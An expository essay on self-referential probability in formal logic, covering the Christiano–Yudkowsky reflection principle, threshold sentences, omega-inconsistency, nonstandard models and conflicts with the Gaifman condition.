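# Omega-inconsistency and nonstandard models in self-referential probability assignments

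## What is a self-referential probability assignment, and what is a standard model?

A probability assignment over a formal language gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely the sentence is to be true. The assignment is self-referential if the language has a symbol for the assignment itself, so that some sentences are about the probabilities it assigns. Such assignments bring the liar paradox (the contradiction that arises from "this sentence is false") into probability theory, which is why logicians and philosophers study them. A reasoner that is unsure about some mathematics and can think about its own uncertainty would also seem to need one.

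Most probability theory assigns probabilities to events. An event is a set of possible outcomes, and it is the same event however it is described. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, credit Rudolf Carnap with the first programme for assigning probabilities to sentences instead. Carnap's small language had names and some one-place predicates but could not express "all" or "some". Haim Gaifman then extended the idea to full first-order logic, which can express both. Once a language has "some", we have to ask how the probability of "some number has property F" should relate to the probabilities of "0 has F", "1 has F" and so on, and much of the trouble with self-referential assignments comes from that question.

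### Sentences about themselves

The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. Its sentences are about numbers, so Kurt Gödel used a mechanical rule to give every sentence its own number, called its code. This turns claims about sentences into claims about numbers. We write 'φ' for the code of the sentence φ. If we add to the language a symbol P for a function on codes, then P('φ') < 1/2 is a sentence of the expanded language, which we read as "the probability of φ is below one half".

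A sentence can refer to itself by accident. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) gives the example of a candidate, Smith, who says that he does not have high credence in anything the man who will be Prime Minister says today. Smith does not know that he is that man, so he has unknowingly made a claim about his own credence in that same claim. The grammar of his sentence does not show this. In formal arithmetic, self-reference can be constructed deliberately. For any property expressible in the language, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "the code of G has this property".

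One could exclude such sentences by using a hierarchy of languages, each able to express only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it, or by treating "the probability is at least a" as a grammatical operator like "not". Campbell-Moore objects that both approaches make it hard to generalise over sentences. For example, neither kind of language can easily express the harmless claim "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief".

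Applying the diagonal lemma to the property "not true" gives the liar sentence, which leads to Alfred Tarski's theorem of the 1930s that truth is undefinable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) state the theorem in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* as the claim that no formula of arithmetic holds of the code of a sentence exactly when the sentence itself holds. If such a formula existed, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to "the formula does not hold of L's code", and L would hold exactly when it did not.

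### The paper of 2013

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way round Tarski's theorem in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which began to circulate as a draft in March 2013. The paper came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. Its introduction, excerpted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), describes two usual responses to Tarski. One is the ladder of languages again, this time for truth. The other leaves some sentences, including the liar, neither true nor false. Christiano and his colleagues found the second unsatisfying because the language then has no predicate for "undefined", and because a great many sentences that nobody would call paradoxical also lose their truth values. They proposed instead to give up the truth predicate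 and let the language contain a symbol for its "subjective probability".

The work began with a problem about artificial reasoners, which Yudkowsky (2013) describes roughly as follows in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. A mathematical system can prove the soundness only of systems weaker than itself, a limit that goes back to a theorem of Martin Löb. An AI that required such a proof before building a successor or rewriting its own code would therefore have to make each new version mathematically weaker than the last. Christiano brought the idea of using probability to avoid this limit to the workshop, where the four spent a week proving that one version after another failed. A version that looked workable emerged a day after the workshop was supposed to end. Yudkowsky wrote that removing Löb's obstacle would still require a computable version of the theory and a worked account of a self-modifying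 agent that uses it.

### Coherent assignments

Not every function from sentences to numbers deserves to be called a probability. A function that gives 1 to "φ and not φ" plainly does not. The condition that the 2013 paper imposes is coherence, and it rests on the notion of a complete theory: a set of sentences that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. A complete consistent theory describes one way for everything to be, as far as the language can describe it. Call the assignment ℙ coherent if there is a probability measure μ over complete consistent theories such that, for every φ,

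ℙ(φ) = μ({T : T contains φ}).

In other words, if one draws a complete theory at random according to μ, then ℙ(φ) is the chance that φ is in it.

There is an equivalent test that makes no mention of measures. Every logical truth must get 1, logically equivalent sentences must get the same value, and ℙ(φ) must always equal ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ). *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a reader's step-by-step guide to the paper, explains how to recover the measure from rules of this kind. List all the sentences and go down the list. At each sentence that the earlier choices leave open, add it with its conditional probability given those choices, and otherwise add its negation. At the end of the infinite list stands a complete consistent theory, and φ belongs to it with probability ℙ(φ). (Commenters on the guide noticed that the draft's own rules left out the one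 about equivalent sentences, and doubted that the rest were enough.)

If ℙ assigns probability 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order theory of the whole numbers, it must also assign probability 1 to every theorem of PA, however hard the theorem is to prove. No computer program can produce such an assignment. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that no computable function is even above one half on all theorems of PA and below one half on everything PA refutes. Coherence therefore describes an ideal reasoner. It also implies that the set of all sentences with probability 1, called the probability-one theory of ℙ, is consistent, because countably many events of probability 1 also have probability 1 jointly, and an event with positive probability cannot be empty.

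### The function and its symbol

"Probability" now refers to two things that are easy to confuse. The outer assignment ℙ is a function that we describe from outside the language. The probability symbol P is part of the language, and different complete theories can give it different values where the axioms leave those values open. Coherence does not require any connection between ℙ and P. The *Walkthrough* gives the example of an assignment with ℙ(φ) = 1 and ℙ(P('φ') = 1) = 0. This assignment gives φ probability 1 but gives probability 0 to the sentence saying that φ has probability 1, and it can still be coherent.

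No coherent assignment allows the obvious remedy, which is to require that a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 1. The requirement then implies that ℙ(G) < 1 if and only if ℙ(P('G') < 1) = 1. Because G and P('G') < 1 are equivalent, this means that ℙ(G) < 1 if and only if ℙ(G) = 1.

Christiano and his co-authors kept one direction of the demand. Their reflection principle is:

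if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Suppose ℙ(φ) is 0.7. The principle requires ℙ to assign probability 1 to the claim that P('φ') lies between 0.69 and 0.71, to the claim that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and so on to any number of decimal places. But the principle does not restrict the probability that ℙ assigns to the claim that P('φ') is exactly 0.7, which can be 0, 1, or anything in between.

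The contrapositive has weak inequalities where the principle has strict ones:

if ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose that ℙ(φ) is below a. For any rational c below ℙ(φ), the principle gives probability 1 to c < P('φ') < a, so the claim that P('φ') is between a and b has probability 0. The case above b is the same. The argument fails if ℙ(φ) is exactly a or b, because every open interval around ℙ(φ) then overlaps the interval from a to b, so the conclusion has to allow the endpoints.

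A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wondered whether ℙ could satisfy a one-way principle trivially, by giving probability 1 to every statement of the form a < P('φ') < b. It cannot, because P stands for a function and has a single value at 'φ', and a coherent assignment cannot be certain that one value lies in two intervals that do not overlap. In the same exchange, a coauthor of the paper conceded that he would have preferred exact statements, but thought the loss modest. He compared it to writing code, where he never relied on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers.

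Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, shows that for any consistent starting theory there is a coherent assignment that gives the theory's axioms probability 1 and obeys the reflection principle. The proof does not give a method for computing one. The principle covers sentences that contain P. The first draft stated the theorem only for sentences without P, and a reader objected that this version was trivial, since an assignment whose only values are 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The reply accepted this and attributed it to a mistake in the statement, since the proof already covered the full language. Threshold sentences, which are equivalent to the claim that their own probability is below a stated number, rule out 0-or-1 assignments there. The reflection principle is a fact about ℙ stated from outside the language. Inner reflection, the single sentence of the language that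 generalises over all φ, a and b, does not get probability 1.

### Standard and nonstandard numbers

An infinitesimal is a nonzero quantity whose size is below 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. No real number is infinitesimal. Since a rational lies between any two different reals, if P('φ') were a real number within every positive rational distance of 0.7, it would equal 0.7, and allowing an infinitesimal error would make no difference. Infinitesimals exist only in a larger number system, where any number that is not infinitely large is infinitesimally close to exactly one real number, called its standard part. For example, if δ is infinitesimal, the standard part of 0.7 + δ is 0.7. The reflection principle then says that in any model where all the probability-one sentences hold, the standard part of P('φ') is ℙ(φ).

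A model, or interpretation, consists of a collection of objects and a meaning for each symbol, which together make every sentence true or false. The standard model of arithmetic has exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on as its numbers, with the usual addition and multiplication. This is the model the axioms are meant to describe, but no set of first-order axioms can single it out. Given any list of sentences true in the standard model, we can add a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The standard model can satisfy any finite number of these sentences if c is large enough. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, the whole list then has a model, in which c is greater than every one of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Models with such extra numbers are called nonstandard. If c is one of the extra numbers, then 1/c is an infinitesimal. Conversely, if the axioms guarantee that every positive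 quantity exceeds 1/n for some whole number n, then a model with a positive infinitesimal must also contain an n greater than all the ordinary ones.

Some consistent theories have no standard model. The textbook example is PA together with the claim that PA is inconsistent, expressed in arithmetic as "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so adding this claim leads to no contradiction. But for each ordinary number, PA proves by a finite check that the number does not code such a proof. The enlarged theory therefore proves that a number coding such a proof exists, and also proves of each ordinary number that it does not code one.

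Logicians call a theory of this kind omega-inconsistent, where omega (ω) is the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. For some property F, the theory proves "some number has F" and also proves, for each number in that sequence, that it lacks F. This is not a contradiction in the ordinary sense, because a proof has finitely many lines and can use only finitely many of the denials. In any model of the theory, a nonstandard number must have F. In the example, that number codes a "proof" of nonstandard length, which nobody could write down. If PA is consistent, the example theory is also wrong about arithmetic, because there is no such proof of standard length. An omega-inconsistent theory need not make an arithmetical error, though, because F may involve symbols from outside arithmetic, such as P.

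### The Gaifman condition

For probabilities the corresponding safeguard is the Gaifman condition, which Gaifman introduced in 1964. It requires that

ℙ(some n has F) = the limit, as n grows, of ℙ(0 has F, or 1 has F, ..., or n has F).

The condition is meant to ensure that an existence claim gets its probability from the candidates one could name. Mercier and colleagues prove that it holds automatically if every model under consideration has exactly the ordinary numbers. The event "some n has F" is then the union of the increasing events on the right-hand side, and the probability of such a union is the limit of the events' probabilities.

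If the probability-one theory of ℙ is omega-inconsistent, ℙ violates the condition by the largest possible amount, since the left side is 1 while every term on the right is 0. Smaller violations are much easier to produce and don't require omega-inconsistency. Suppose ℙ puts half its weight on the complete theory of the standard model and half on some complete theory that extends PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Then the sentence "there is a proof of 0 = 1" has probability 1/2, but for every n, the probability that such a proof exists among the first n candidates is 0, so the condition fails. Yet every sentence with probability 1 is true in the standard model, so the probability-one theory is not omega-inconsistent.

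Some failures of the condition are more serious than others. Mercier and colleagues also show that a coherent assignment which gives PA probability 1 and satisfies the condition must give probability 1 to every truth of pure arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. PA settles the simplest sentences by calculation, and the condition then fixes the probabilities of more complex sentences, one quantifier at a time. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment. Somebody who gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.9 violates the condition, but this is not foolish. It is harder to justify being certain that a number with F exists while also being certain that no nameable number has F.

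This happens in the 2013 construction. Campbell-Moore notes that, for a certain property, it assigns probability 1 to "some number has it" but, for every n, probability 0 to "one of 0, ..., n has it". *Infinitesimally False* argues that the philosopher Hartry Field was too hasty in rejecting a theory of truth that he had rated above all the others he had considered so far. Field rejected it because Greg Restall had shown that a version with quantifiers must be omega-inconsistent. Christiano and his co-authors end their paper by claiming that the obstructions the liar presents "can be overcome by tolerating an infinitesimal error".

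## What probability does a sentence about its own probability get?

Under the reflection principle, the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" must have a probability of exactly 30%. Yudkowsky used this example to introduce the 2013 construction. Every probability seems wrong for the statement, because it is true if you assign it less than 30% and false if you assign it 30% or more.

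### Ruling out every value but one

The formal version is a threshold sentence. Take a rational number p strictly between 0 and 1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that the axioms prove equivalent to P('G') < p. Since ℙ is coherent and gives the axioms probability 1, it must give the two equivalent sentences the same value:

ℙ(G) = ℙ(P('G') < p).

Suppose first that ℙ(G) is above p. It is also below 2, so the reflection principle, with a = p and b = 2, gives probability 1 to the claim that P('G') lies between p and 2. The claim that P('G') < p then has probability 0. By the equation, ℙ(G) is 0, which contradicts the assumption that it is above p.

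Now suppose that ℙ(G) is below p. Since ℙ(G) is also above -1, the principle gives probability 1 to the claim that P('G') lies between -1 and p. The claim that P('G') < p then has probability 1, and so does G. This contradicts the assumption, because 1 is not below p.

The only value left is p, so every assignment that obeys the principle has ℙ(G) = p. At least one such assignment exists, by the fixed-point theorem. The axioms usually leave a sentence's probability much less constrained. If they are the axioms of PA, for example, one assignment that obeys the principle can give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.2 and another 0.9.

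The value p itself does not lead to a contradiction, because both arguments used an interval with p as an endpoint and ℙ(G) strictly inside it, and no such interval exists if ℙ(G) is p. The principle then applies only to intervals with p in their interior, and it gives probability 1 to claims such as "P('G') is between p - 0.001 and p + 0.001". These claims are compatible with P('G') being slightly below p, equal to p, or slightly above it. The principle therefore does not restrict the probability of P('G') < p, and the equation can hold with p on both sides.

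A principle of exact self-knowledge would bring the contradiction back. If ℙ(φ) = p always implied ℙ(P('φ') = p) = 1, then ℙ(G) = p would give P('G') < p probability 0, so G would also have probability 0. The *Walkthrough* attributes this contradiction to the two-way version of the reflection principle, which is not quite right for p below 1. When ℙ(G) = p, the two-way version implies only that "P('G') is between a and p" does not have probability 1, and a probability of p satisfies that. Refuting the two-way version takes a threshold of 1, while exact self-knowledge already fails at 0.3.

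A graph shows the difference. The horizontal axis is a trial value x for ℙ(G), and the vertical axis is the value that G must have if P('G') is as close to x as the reflection principle requires. The height is 1 to the left of p and 0 to the right. A trial value x works if the height there equals x, so that the graph meets the diagonal. With exact self-knowledge, the height at p would be 0, and the graph would jump over the diagonal without touching it. The reflection principle allows every height from 0 to 1 at p, which adds a vertical segment that meets the diagonal at height p.

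Kakutani's theorem deals with functions of this kind, which can have a set of values at a single point. The proof, as the *Walkthrough* sketches it, treats all sentences at once. It starts with the coherent assignments that give the axioms probability 1. For each one, it takes the set of all assignments that give probability 1 to the interval claims true of the original assignment. The theorem then supplies an assignment that belongs to its own set and therefore obeys the reflection principle.

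### A threshold of 0.3

For p = 0.3, the values come out as follows.

| Sentence | Probability under ℙ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P('G') is between 0.29 and 0.31 | 1 | Reflection principle, since ℙ(G) = 0.3 |
| P('G') < 0.3 | 0.3 | Equivalent to G |
| P('G') ≥ 0.3 | 0.7 | Negation of the line above |
| P('G') = 0.3 | Some value from 0 to 0.7 | The principle does not settle it |
| P('G') > 0.3 | The rest of the 0.7 | The principle does not settle it |

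Yudkowsky glossed the result as about a 30% chance of P('G') being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance of it being a tiny bit over. This puts the whole 0.7 on "above", but if the starting axioms do not mention P, every division of the 0.7 between "equal" and "above" occurs in some assignment that obeys the principle. For any number e from 0 to 0.7, the fixed-point proof can be restricted to assignments that give G probability 0.3 and give "P('G') = 0.3" probability e. The proof still works because no finite list of intervals around 0.3 conflicts with P('G') being just below 0.3, equal to it or just above it, so the three cases can always be mixed in the chosen proportions.

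Each interval claim that has probability 1 excludes only values at some positive distance from 0.3. None of these claims determines whether the value is below, equal to or above 0.3, so one can be certain of the value to every decimal place and still unsure whether it is below 0.3.

An ordinary random real number cannot behave like this, because it would have to equal 0.3. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post reported that a friend studying physics had suggested the answer should be "like a delta function around 30%", an infinitely narrow spike at that point. This is right to any rational precision, since any interval with 0.3 in its interior gets all the probability. But a spike exactly at 0.3 would give "below 0.3" probability 0, and G must have probability 0.3. That probability has to come from models in which P('G') is less than 0.3 by an infinitesimal.

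If we read P as a name for ℙ, as its designers intended, then G is false, because it is equivalent to ℙ(G) < 0.3 and ℙ(G) is 0.3. Someone who can see the assignment from outside therefore knows that G is false, but the assignment can't give it a probability below 0.3. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a blog post by Maurmann from August 2014, describes 0.3 as contradicting G "only slightly", since noticing the conflict would require a comparison at infinite precision. The same reasoning applies at every threshold p. The result looks harmless when p is near 0, because a false sentence gets a low probability, but when p = 0.99 the sentence is just as false and has probability 0.99.

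### Thresholds of 1 and 0

Now let G be equivalent to P('G') < 1. If ℙ(G) were below 1, the reflection principle would assign probability 1 to P('G') < 1, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. So ℙ(G) = 1, even though G is equivalent to the statement that its own probability is below 1.

G has probability 1, so the equivalent sentence P('G') < 1 does too. The reflection principle also gives probability 1 to P('G') > 0.99, P('G') > 0.9999 and so on. For every positive rational number ε, the assignment therefore gives probability 1 to the claim that P('G') falls short of 1 by less than ε.

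Every assignment that obeys the principle has ℙ(G) = 1 and ℙ(P('G') = 1) = 0. The *Walkthrough* complained that an assignment with this pair of values for a sentence, which coherence alone allows, "lies about itself". The principle does rule out larger discrepancies. For example, if ℙ(φ) = 1, then "P('φ') < 0.99" has probability 0.

Let G be equivalent to P('G') = 0. If ℙ(G) were positive, it would exceed 1/n for some whole number n, and the principle would give probability 1 to P('G') > 1/n. G would then have probability 0, which is a contradiction, so ℙ(G) = 0. Since G is equivalent to P('G') = 0, the assignment gives probability 1 to P('G') ≠ 0. It also gives probability 1 to P('G') < 1/n for each ordinary n. If the axioms exclude negative probabilities, P('G') must be a positive infinitesimal. The commenter on Yudkowsky's post who gave this argument took it to mean that the theorem produces,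 in a sense, only nonstandard models, and the person who replied agreed. The argument also leads to omega-inconsistency, since 1/n must be below P('G') for some n, but is not for any ordinary n.

If P names ℙ, the first endpoint sentence is false but has probability 1, and the second has probability 0 but is true, because ℙ(G) is 0.

### The exchange over exact comparisons

In 2013, a reader troubled by the first of these results commented on Yudkowsky's post. He used a sentence G equivalent to -1 < P('G') < 1, which expresses "below 1" in the form that the reflection principle uses. He derived ℙ(G) = 1 as above, then wrote that P('G') = 1 too, "since the two P's are the same formal object". This makes G false, so a false sentence has probability 1. He also suspected a worse problem. If we can prove that the probability is 1, perhaps the formal system can too. It would then refute G, and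 its own theorem "not G" would have probability 0.

Christiano replied that one should not expect exact statements to behave well. The assignment can be wrong about its own values by an infinitesimal, so it can be wrong about whether the probability of G is exactly 1 or slightly less. On the second worry, we can prove that the probability is 1, but the system cannot.

Our proof that ℙ(G) = 1 cannot be reproduced inside the system, because our proof uses the reflection principle as a general fact about ℙ. The probability-one theory contains only particular consequences of that fact, one for each sentence and interval. For this G, they amount to claims that P('G') is within 0.01 of 1, within 0.0001 of 1, and so on, and no finite number of them implies P('G') = 1. Christiano added that inner reflection, the sentence that expresses the general principle inside the language, has probability 0.

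The reader's proof by contradiction is sound because it takes place outside the system, where we can reason about ℙ exactly. Another participant at first objected that the system never has exact access to its own probabilities, but then withdrew the objection. The reader also asked whether the particular reflection claims might be inconsistent with the axioms. They cannot be, because both belong to the probability-one theory, which is consistent.

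So the system does not collapse, but the reader's first complaint is still correct. Christiano concedes this in his reply and describes the error as infinitesimal. That is a fair description of the error about P('G'), whose value is off by less than any positive rational number, but not of the error about G. An exact comparison changes from true to false at a single point, so an infinitesimal error about the quantity can be the largest possible error about the sentence.

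The endpoint sentence also shows why the contrapositive of the reflection principle has to allow the endpoints, because "P('G') is strictly between -1 and 1" has probability 1 even though ℙ(G) is 1. A commenter and one of the paper's authors noted in the same discussion that, in general, the system assigns probability 1 to more strict inequalities than are true and to fewer weak ones. For the endpoint sentence, P('G') < 1 is false of ℙ but has probability 1, and P('G') ≥ 1 is true of ℙ but has probability 0.

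The analogy with floating-point numbers suggests that avoiding exact comparisons altogether would lose nothing in practice. The analogy is persuasive if P is used only to compare probabilities and a small margin is acceptable. It is less persuasive if a reasoner divides one probability by another, as another example from the same comments suggests.

In this example, G is equivalent to P('G') < 0.1, so ℙ(G) = 0.1. An agent can take action B, which pays 5, or action A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. A would be worth 9 if the agent used ℙ(G), but it uses the probability of G *given that it takes A*, which is P('G and the agent takes A') divided by P('the agent takes A'). If ℙ assigns probability 0 to "the agent takes A", the numerator and denominator can both be infinitesimal. The reflection principle keeps both of them below 1/n for every ordinary n but does not restrict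 their ratio. The commenter described an assignment under which the ratio is certainly above 0.5, and as far as he could tell it satisfied every requirement. A then appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, and the probability of 0 assigned to A turns out to be accurate.

Another commenter had met similar problems and concluded that the reflection principle is too weak for agents that choose in this way. He also doubted that it could simply be strengthened. If the principle had to hold even assuming that the agent takes A, then A would not be the best choice under that assumption, which conflicts with the agent having chosen it. No comparison in the example requires infinite precision, since 0.5 is far from 0.1. The problem comes from a ratio of two quantities, even though the assignment is correct about each of them to every decimal place.

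### A sentence that affirms its own probability

Reversing the inequality changes the result. Let H be equivalent to P('H') > p, again with p strictly between 0 and 1. If ℙ(H) is above p, the reflection principle assigns probability 1 to P('H') > p, so ℙ(H) = 1. If ℙ(H) is below p, the same reasoning gives ℙ(H) = 0. If ℙ(H) is exactly p, the principle leaves open whether P('H') exceeds p, as it did for G, and no contradiction follows. The elementary argument therefore allows ℙ(H) to be 0, p or 1.

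The graph now has height 0 to the left of p and 1 to the right, with a vertical segment at p, so it meets the diagonal three times. In Maurmann's terms, a threshold sentence such as G repels its probability from both extremes, whereas a self-affirming sentence attracts it to them. Assigning 0.8 to a sentence equivalent to "my probability is above 0.3" makes that sentence certain, and assigning 0.2 makes its negation certain.

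| Sentence, with 0 < p < 1 | Possible values of ℙ |
|---|---|
| G, equivalent to P('G') < p | p |
| H, equivalent to P('H') > p | 0, p or 1 |

Maurmann thought it possible that some self-affirming sentences would come out true, some false and some in the middle. He found this unsatisfying, because ordinary logic settles a closely related case. By Löb's theorem, PA proves any sentence that is equivalent to the claim that PA proves that sentence. He tried to find a probabilistic version of the theorem that would settle H in the same way, but failed.

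The reflection principle alone cannot determine which of the three values H gets, at least if the starting axioms do not mention P. For each value, the fixed-point proof can be restricted to assignments that give H that value. If the value is 1, the interval claims about P('H') cluster around 1 and are compatible with H. If it is 0, they cluster around 0 and are compatible with H's negation. If it is p, they are compatible with both, so the two cases can be mixed in the proportions p and 1 - p. Each of the three values therefore belongs to some assignment that obeys the principle. Two such assignments can share all their axioms and each be correct about its own value for H, even though one gives H probability 1 and the other gives it 0.

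## Why is the assignment omega-inconsistent about its own probability symbol?

Every threshold sentence in the previous section compares its own probability with one fixed number. Omega-inconsistency comes from a sentence that contains infinitely many comparisons. Let H be equivalent to

for some natural number n, P('H') < 1 − 1/(n+1).

The thresholds 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1 without reaching it. H therefore amounts to the claim that its own probability is below at least one of them. We write F(n) for "P('H') < 1 − 1/(n+1)", so H is equivalent to "F(n) holds for some n". The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence, as it supplied the threshold sentences.

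### The derivation

Suppose that ℙ(H) is below 1. Then 1 − ℙ(H) is a positive real number, and every positive real number is greater than 1/(n+1) for some ordinary n. Choose such an n, so that ℙ(H) < 1 − 1/(n+1). If ℙ(H) were 0.95, for example, n = 20 would do, because 1 − 1/21 is about 0.952. Since ℙ(H) is also above −1, the reflection principle gives

ℙ(−1 < P('H') < 1 − 1/(n+1)) = 1.

The sentence in the brackets implies F(n), which implies "some n has F". A coherent assignment gives a consequence at least as much probability as its premise, so "some n has F" has probability 1. H is equivalent to "some n has F", so it also has probability 1. This contradicts the supposition, so ℙ(H) = 1.

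Now take any ordinary number n. Since ℙ(H) is 1, it lies strictly between 1 − 1/(n+1) and 2, and the reflection principle gives

ℙ(1 − 1/(n+1) < P('H') < 2) = 1.

This time the sentence in the brackets contradicts F(n), so F(n) has probability 0 and its negation has probability 1. The argument works for every ordinary n. The probability-one theory therefore contains "some n has F" along with "0 lacks F", "1 lacks F", "2 lacks F" and so on, which makes it omega-inconsistent.

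The derivation uses the fact that every positive real number exceeds some 1/(n+1). This fails in number systems with infinitesimals, so we applied it only to 1 − ℙ(H), which is a real number by definition, and never to the value of P('H'). The second half of the derivation also requires the reflection principle to allow bounds outside the range from 0 to 1. If b could not exceed 1, no interval would have 1 strictly inside it, and the principle would not constrain sentences with probability 1.

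The starting axioms need only prove the equivalence that defines H, handle particular fractions correctly, and imply that no value is both above and below the same fraction. If the language also has variables for fractions or real numbers, "some n" must be restricted to natural numbers. Campbell-Moore (2016) does this in *Self-Referential Probability* with a predicate for "is a natural number". Without the restriction, a very large fraction could serve as the witness for H, so the denials for 0, 1, 2 and so on would not establish omega-inconsistency.

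### Why "P('G') < 1" is not enough

The endpoint sentence G, equivalent to P('G') < 1, also has probability 1, and so does P('G') > 1 − 1/(n+1) for each ordinary n. G is a simpler sentence, but it gives the same result only if no value of P falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal. We need this assumption because G is not a claim that some natural number has a property. To get such a claim, we have to pass from "P('G') is below 1" to "P('G') is below 1 by more than 1/(n+1), for some n".

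Many, but not all, starting theories include that assumption. Campbell-Moore's thesis lists the usual first-order axioms for the real numbers, which cover the arithmetic operations, the ordering and the existence of roots. Number systems with infinitesimals also satisfy all of these axioms.

The natural numbers can remain just 0, 1, 2 and so on while P takes its values in a system that has a positive infinitesimal δ. If P('G') is 1 − δ, then P('G') < 1 is true, and P('G') > 1 − 1/(n+1) is true for every natural number n. These sentences are all true together with the standard natural numbers, so they do not form an omega-inconsistent theory on their own.

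The same approach fails for H. If P('H') is 1 − δ, it is above 1 − 1/(n+1) for every ordinary n. This interpretation has no other natural numbers, so no n has F, and H is false. A value that fell short of 1 by more than 1/(n+1) for some n would make H true, but it would violate one of the claims that the reflection principle makes certain. So no choice of values for P makes H and all the denials true over the standard numbers.

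The nearest published result uses a version of G. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* replaces the function symbol with a three-place relation that holds between a, 'φ' and b when the probability of φ lies between a and b. It calls a complete theory standard if (1) its arithmetic is that of the ordinary numbers and (2) the relation correctly describes the values of some function from sentences to real numbers. It proves that a coherent assignment obeying the reflection principle gives probability 0 to any set of standard theories. With G, the proof needs the second condition, because the contradiction comes from the fact that no real number is below 1 and also above every rational below 1. With H, the first condition is enough, provided that the axioms prevent the relation from placing one probability in two disjoint intervals. This proviso is unnecessary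 with a function symbol.

### Which theory has the defect?

The probability-one theory is consistent, since ℙ is coherent, but it is omega-inconsistent. H is compatible with any finite number of the denials. For example, if P('H') were 0.9995, it would be above the first thousand thresholds, the last of which is 0.999, and H would still be true because 2,000 has F. We can do the same for any finite number of thresholds, but no ordinary value exceeds all of them while keeping H true.

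A contradiction follows if we add the omega rule, which lets us conclude "no n has F" from the infinitely many premises "0 lacks F", "1 lacks F" and so on. No finite proof can apply this rule. Logicians sometimes add it to exclude nonstandard numbers, as Campbell-Moore does for a different theory of self-referential probability.

The probability-one theory is omega-inconsistent, but the axioms from which the construction starts need not be. PA, for instance, is omega-consistent because it is true of the standard numbers. It remains omega-consistent if we add only the claims that the reflection principle makes certain, such as "P('H') is between 0.99 and 1.01", because the standard numbers, with P interpreted as ℙ, satisfy PA and all of these claims.

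On that reading H is false, since ℙ(H) is 1 and 1 is not below any of the thresholds. H therefore cannot follow from PA and the reflection claims. It belongs to the probability-one theory because any value of ℙ(H) other than 1 would violate the reflection principle, as we showed by reasoning outside the theory. On the intended reading all the denials are true, and H is the only false sentence among those that make the theory omega-inconsistent.

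### The conflict with the Gaifman condition

Because the thresholds in H increase, if a number has F, so does every larger number. "One of 0, ..., n has F" is therefore equivalent to F(n), which has probability 0 for every ordinary n. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability of "some n has F" would be the limit of these probabilities, which is 0, but the assignment gives it probability 1.

We assumed only that ℙ is coherent, gives the axioms probability 1 and obeys the reflection principle, so no assignment with these properties satisfies the Gaifman condition. The same holds for any starting theory that can express H and prove the elementary facts about fractions.

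Lower thresholds produce smaller violations. Let K be equivalent to "for some natural number n, P('K') < 0.3 − 1/(n+1)". If ℙ(K) were below 0.3, it would be below 0.3 − 1/(n+1) for some ordinary n, and the reflection principle would make K certain, which is a contradiction. ℙ(K) cannot be above 0.3 either, for the same reason as with the threshold sentences, so it is 0.3. For each ordinary n, the principle then makes it certain that P('K') is above 0.3 − 1/(n+1), so K has probability 0.3 even though its instance for each ordinary n has probability 0.

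| | H | K |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at n | 1 − 1/(n+1) | 0.3 − 1/(n+1) |
| Probability that 9 is a witness | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that 999,999 is a witness | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that one of 0, ..., n is a witness, for any ordinary n | 0 | 0 |
| Limit as n grows | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that some n is a witness | 1 | 0.3 |

Replacing 0.3 with any other rational number between 0 and 1 gives a violation of that size. K alone does not make the probability-one theory omega-inconsistent, because that would require the existence claim to have probability 1.

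The graph from the previous section, with trial values of ℙ(H) on the horizontal axis, shows how the Gaifman condition would affect H. To the left of 1, the reflection principle forces the height to be 1. At 1, it allows any height from 0 to 1, so the graph meets the diagonal there. The Gaifman condition would force the height at 1 to be 0, so the graph would never meet the diagonal. Exact self-knowledge had the same effect on the threshold sentences.

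The fixed-point proof does not work if it is restricted to assignments that satisfy the Gaifman condition, because Kakutani's theorem needs the set of candidates to contain the limit of every convergent sequence in it, and this set does not. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, consider a model with standard numbers in which P('H') is 1 − 1/(k+1), and an assignment that is certain of everything true in that model. H is true in the k-th model, with k+1 as a witness, and the k-th assignment satisfies the condition because it rests on a single standard model. But F(n) is false from the n-th model onwards, so any limit of these assignments gives H probability 1 and every F(n) probability 0. The limit therefore violates the condition, and any witness to H must be a nonstandard number.

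Gaifman and Snir made the condition part of their definition of a probability, so by their standard an assignment that obeys the reflection principle is not a probability. Violating the condition here also leads to what they called dogmatism, which is giving a consistent sentence probability 0, so that no later evidence can raise it. The assignment gives probability 0 to "no n has F", although this sentence is true if P names ℙ, and is consistent with the starting axioms, at least if these are true of the standard numbers and place no restriction on P. Someone who checked "0 lacks F", "1 lacks F" and so on would confirm every instance, but each instance already had probability 1, so conditioning on it would change nothing.

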